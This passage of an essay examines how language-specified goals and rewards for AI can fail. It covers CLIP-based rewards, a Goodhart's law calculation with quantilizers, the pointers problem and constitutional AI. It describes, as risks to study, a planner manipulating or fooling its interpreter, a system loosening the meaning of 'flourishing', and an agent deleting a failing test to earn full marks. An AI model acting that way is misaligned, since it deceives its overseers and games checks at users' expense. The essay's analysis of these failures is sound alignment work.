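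The researchers also tried a second sentence, "a humanoid robot", which describes the scene without the goal. The difference between the two sentences gives a direction that represents only the kneeling, so the reward can give less weight to everything else in the picture, such as the background. Adding the second sentence brought the rewards closer to people's judgements of which pictures showed kneeling, especially for the smaller versions of CLIP. The method is close to Steiner's idea of a phrase that picks out a direction.

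The size of the model mattered even more. The team tested four versions of CLIP, and the robot learned to kneel only with the largest. Agreement with people's labels improved smoothly from one version to the next, but success at the task jumped from 0% to 100%, so nobody could have predicted from the agreement scores when the method would start to work. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) found the same trend in two other simulated settings, where larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents.

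CLIP covers only part of Steiner's design. It puts pictures and sentences in one space but has no memory and makes no predictions, so it can reward only what a single picture shows, such as kneeling, but not kneeling until the bell rings. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) addresses another part, in which text changes what a system expects to happen. Telling such a system that a bridge is closed changes all its plans for crossing the river, whatever their goals.

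CLIP is very old by late-2026 standards, and current models would have no trouble with crossed arms. Other problems do not depend on the model. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that the reward will be wrong whenever the sentence leaves out something the person intended, which becomes more likely as tasks become more complicated. They recommend independent monitoring and, for complicated tasks, a model that can discuss the task with the user. They did not study how reliable such rewards remain when an agent optimises them hard, and left that for later work.

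### The best of a thousand plans

A simple numerical example illustrates Goodhart's law. Suppose a machine scores 1,000 plans for a woman's holiday by how well each matches the phrase "a holiday she would love". Each plan has a true value $V$, and its score is $X = V + E$, where $E$ is the scoring error. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent standard normal variables, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

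The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The scores are more spread out than the values, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the top score is about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid X = x] = \frac{x}{2}$$

The top-scoring plan is worth about 2.3, half its score, but it is still better than almost 99% of the plans. Searching a million plans raises the top score to about 6.9 and the true worth of the top-scoring plan to about 3.4. If all scoring errors were like this, Goodhart's law would make the chosen plans fall short of their scores but would pose little danger.

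The danger comes from error distributions with heavier tails, in which very large errors are more common. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme example that is easy to calculate with. Half of its errors fall between −1 and 1, so in everyday use it looks much like the normal distribution. But one error in 16 is above 5, compared with one in 3.5 million for the normal distribution.

| How the machine picks a plan | Worth with normal errors | Worth with Cauchy errors |
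|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the 100 best scores of 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| The best score of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| The best score of 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.000006 |

With Cauchy errors, the top score among 1,000 plans is typically about 460, but the plan behind it is worth hardly more than one picked at random, because a very high score is evidence of a large error and almost nothing else. For a score of 10 with normal errors, a value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a value of 0 plus an error of 10, since two moderately rare events are far more likely than one extremely rare one. With Cauchy errors, a value of 0 plus an error of 10 is about 69,000 times as likely as a value of 5 plus an error of 5.

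Real scores usually have a maximum, as CLIP's similarity does, so real errors are not this extreme. The comparison still applies if it is easier to reach the top of the scale through an error than through a good plan. For a concept learned from text, that seems likely when a plan interferes with the scoring, such as by seizing the text channel, or when it leads to situations nobody has written about, where the concept's errors may be much larger than they were in training.

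One precaution, shown in the second row of the table, is to have the machine pick at random from the top tenth of plans. Alignment researchers call such a machine a quantilizer. It gives up about half of the benefit if errors are normally distributed, but does more than 50 times better than the full search if they follow a Cauchy distribution. Somebody still has to choose how far it should search, and the right choice depends on rare errors that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal.

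*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that a trained model may fail to satisfy the objective it was trained on, so its behaviour can differ from what the developers intended both because of this failure and because of errors in the objective itself. The paper cites recent mathematical results showing that strong optimisation can turn such a difference into a serious failure, even if the model does roughly what its developers wanted in most situations.

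The Alignment Newsletter was less worried about systems pursuing instructions literally to extremes. In its view, a system that understands an instruction also understands that it should not do this. Any system with common sense knows that somebody who asks for a warm house does not want it at 60°C. The newsletter expected ordinary research to supply the common sense, and thought the hard part was getting a system to act on its correct interpretation of the instruction.

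This is right about understanding, and it exposes a flaw in Steiner's design. The understanding is in the mappings between text and internal states, but a separate rule moves the world as far as possible in the chosen direction. The system could represent that nobody wants the house at 60°C, and the rule would still heat it to 60°C, because the direction "warm" has no stopping point. In a better design, the interpretation of the instruction would also determine how far to go.

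### What people cannot see

People can correct a machine that misinterprets them only if they notice the mistake. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI system that finds out what somebody wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The snapshots are unlikely to show it unless the system already treats it as important enough to point out. If they don't show it, the person would rank that world about equally with an otherwise similar one without the genocide, despite strongly preferring the second.

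A system that optimises for such rankings optimises for people's estimates of how good a world is. *The pointers problem distilled* describes the likely result as a world in which any suffering is acceptable as long as nobody can see it. This is another case of Goodhart's law, and the error can be very large because there is no limit to how bad the unseen part of a world can be. More rankings would not help, because people would make the same mistake every time.

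The person cares about the people in that country, and pictures are only evidence about them. To serve the person, a system has to connect that concern to whatever in its own model corresponds to those people. Steiner had run into the same obstacle while trying to teach a machine to interpret examples as hints. If somebody points at real strawberries and leaves out the plastic ones, the omission is informative only to a machine that treats the examples as a person's attempt to communicate. Somebody first has to tell the machine which part of the world that person is, which already requires a way to refer to things.

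Language helps here more than snapshots do. A system that has learned the word "genocide" from text has also learned that people want to know when a genocide is happening, so it can tell them without waiting for somebody to notice it. But it has to apply the word to the same events that people do, and report those events even when this will lower its score.

Armstrong attached a similar caveat to the claim in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. A language model works with descriptions, and an excellent textual understanding of "ensure human flourishing" is of little use if the system's concepts of "human" and "flourishing" differ from ours. One reader thought the caveat unnecessary because a model that learns the patterns in text also learns about the world. For example, people write that dogs are mammals more often than they write that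 dogs are reptiles, because dogs are mammals. Another reader noted that text models in early 2023 handled simple physical reasoning much better than video models did.

The readers have a good case about ordinary meaning, since current models could hardly describe photographs or operate software if their words were not connected to anything. The reply in the discussion raised a different problem. Even if a system starts with the correct meanings, a goal stated in words gives it an incentive to change them. The system can "ensure human flourishing" much more easily if it lets "flourishing" come to mean something less demanding.

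The first reader answered that this can happen only if the part of the system that pursues the goal also controls the part that interprets it. A language model has no incentive to distort the word "flourishing", since it gains nothing when people flourish. So engineers could use one system to interpret goals and another to plan. The next reply was that the planner would then have an incentive to manipulate or fool the interpreter.

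That reply does not require a planner that sets out to deceive. In the holiday example, the machine only searched many plans and took the one that scored highest, which was enough to find the plans on which the scoring was most wrong. A planner that searches for whatever a separate interpreter will approve does the same thing. Separating the two stops the planner from rewriting the meaning of "flourishing", but the planner can still find a case that the interpreter misjudges.

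A second interpreter would help if it made different mistakes from the first. In the example with normal errors, averaging two scores with independent errors raises the worth of the top plan from 2.3 to about 2.6. If both interpreters learned from the same text and shared their errors, averaging would add nothing. The pointers problem also applies to both, because neither can account for anything that the planner's description leaves out.

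### Principles written in ordinary language

Companies that build language models now do something close to what Steiner imagined. Rocamonde and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers had begun to use the models as a source of rewards. The best-known method is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write principles in plain English, and a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers makes such answers more likely. A model then judges which answer in each pair fits the principles better, and these judgements become the reward for further training.

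The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies heavily on folk psychology. Anthropic generally favours explaining its reasons and encouraging good judgement over strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals behind a request and the standards that a person would not think to mention. It also explains that words such as "good" and "wise" have their ordinary meanings in the document. Anthropic thus relies on what the model has already learned from text for much of what these words mean.

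Critics of such methods doubt that written instructions can contain enough information. *Natural language alignment* reports that nearly every conventional safety researcher its author spoke to raised this objection, often adding that a system might deceive people or collude with other systems. It answers that the command doesn't have to contain the information, because the model already learned a detailed picture of the world by predicting text. A 20-bit command can pick out one of about a million concepts the model already has, but it can't supply a concept the model lacks or make the model honest.

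Steiner's system would choose whichever action moves the whole world furthest in a given direction. In current practice, a model trained on a constitution instead learns to give answers that a judge prefers, one conversation or task at a time. This limits the effect of any single misunderstanding, and the constitution is long enough to describe what counts as going too far. But the judge still makes errors, and training still favors answers that score well. If the judge prefers confident answers to accurate ones, training will produce confident answers, even when the constitution requires honesty. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match the description.

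### Knowing what people want and being moved by it

Con artists need to know what their victims want, often better than the victims' friends do, but they use that knowledge to exploit people rather than help them. Almost everything that training on text has been shown to teach is knowledge of this kind, so a system could have all of it and still not act on anybody's behalf.

In Steiner's scheme, the connection between knowledge and action is explicit because designers choose the phrase and build the rule that pursues it. The connection is harder to locate in a language model. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that training on text turns observations into behaviour in a way that has no parallel in people. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" itself, but a person who hears someone speak does not start moving their own mouth in the same way. So if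 a model trained only on text gives kind advice, it does so because people would write kind advice in that context. If a system with a brain-like design gave the same advice, it would do so as part of a plan that it pursues because of the rewards it has received.

The two explanations predict the same advice in familiar conversations, but different behaviour when the advice that earns the most reward is not in the person's interests. In those cases, a model that imitates good advisers should still give good advice, while a system that plans for reward should give whatever advice earns the most. Modern assistants are a mixture, since developers train them first on text and then with rewards. The more reward training they receive, the less their knowledge of people indicates how they will use it.

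One proposal is to keep an AI system's goal in words. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* discusses programs that repeatedly call a language model, store their goals and beliefs as readable text, and use them to make plans. People can use folk psychology directly to predict such a program's behavior, because they can read its goals and beliefs. The essay argues that this makes it much easier to give a system the right goal and keep it from accidentally learning a different one.

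Being able to read the goal is an advantage, but the words in the file guide the program only through the model that reads them. Suppose the goal in the file is "book Anna the holiday she would love", but the model has learned from its rewards to finish bookings quickly. It may book the first hotel that fits the dates. Someone checking the file would find nothing wrong, because the file doesn't show whether the model follows it.

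Engineers can test for this difference by checking a model's knowledge and its actions separately. They could give the model, acting as an agent, a task with a shortcut that earns full marks but that the user would object to, such as deleting a failing software test. They would also describe the same situation to the model in a fresh conversation and ask whether the user would mind. If the model answers no, it has failed to learn what people want, and better folk psychology might help. If it answers yes but takes the shortcut anyway, more text about what people want will not fix the problem.
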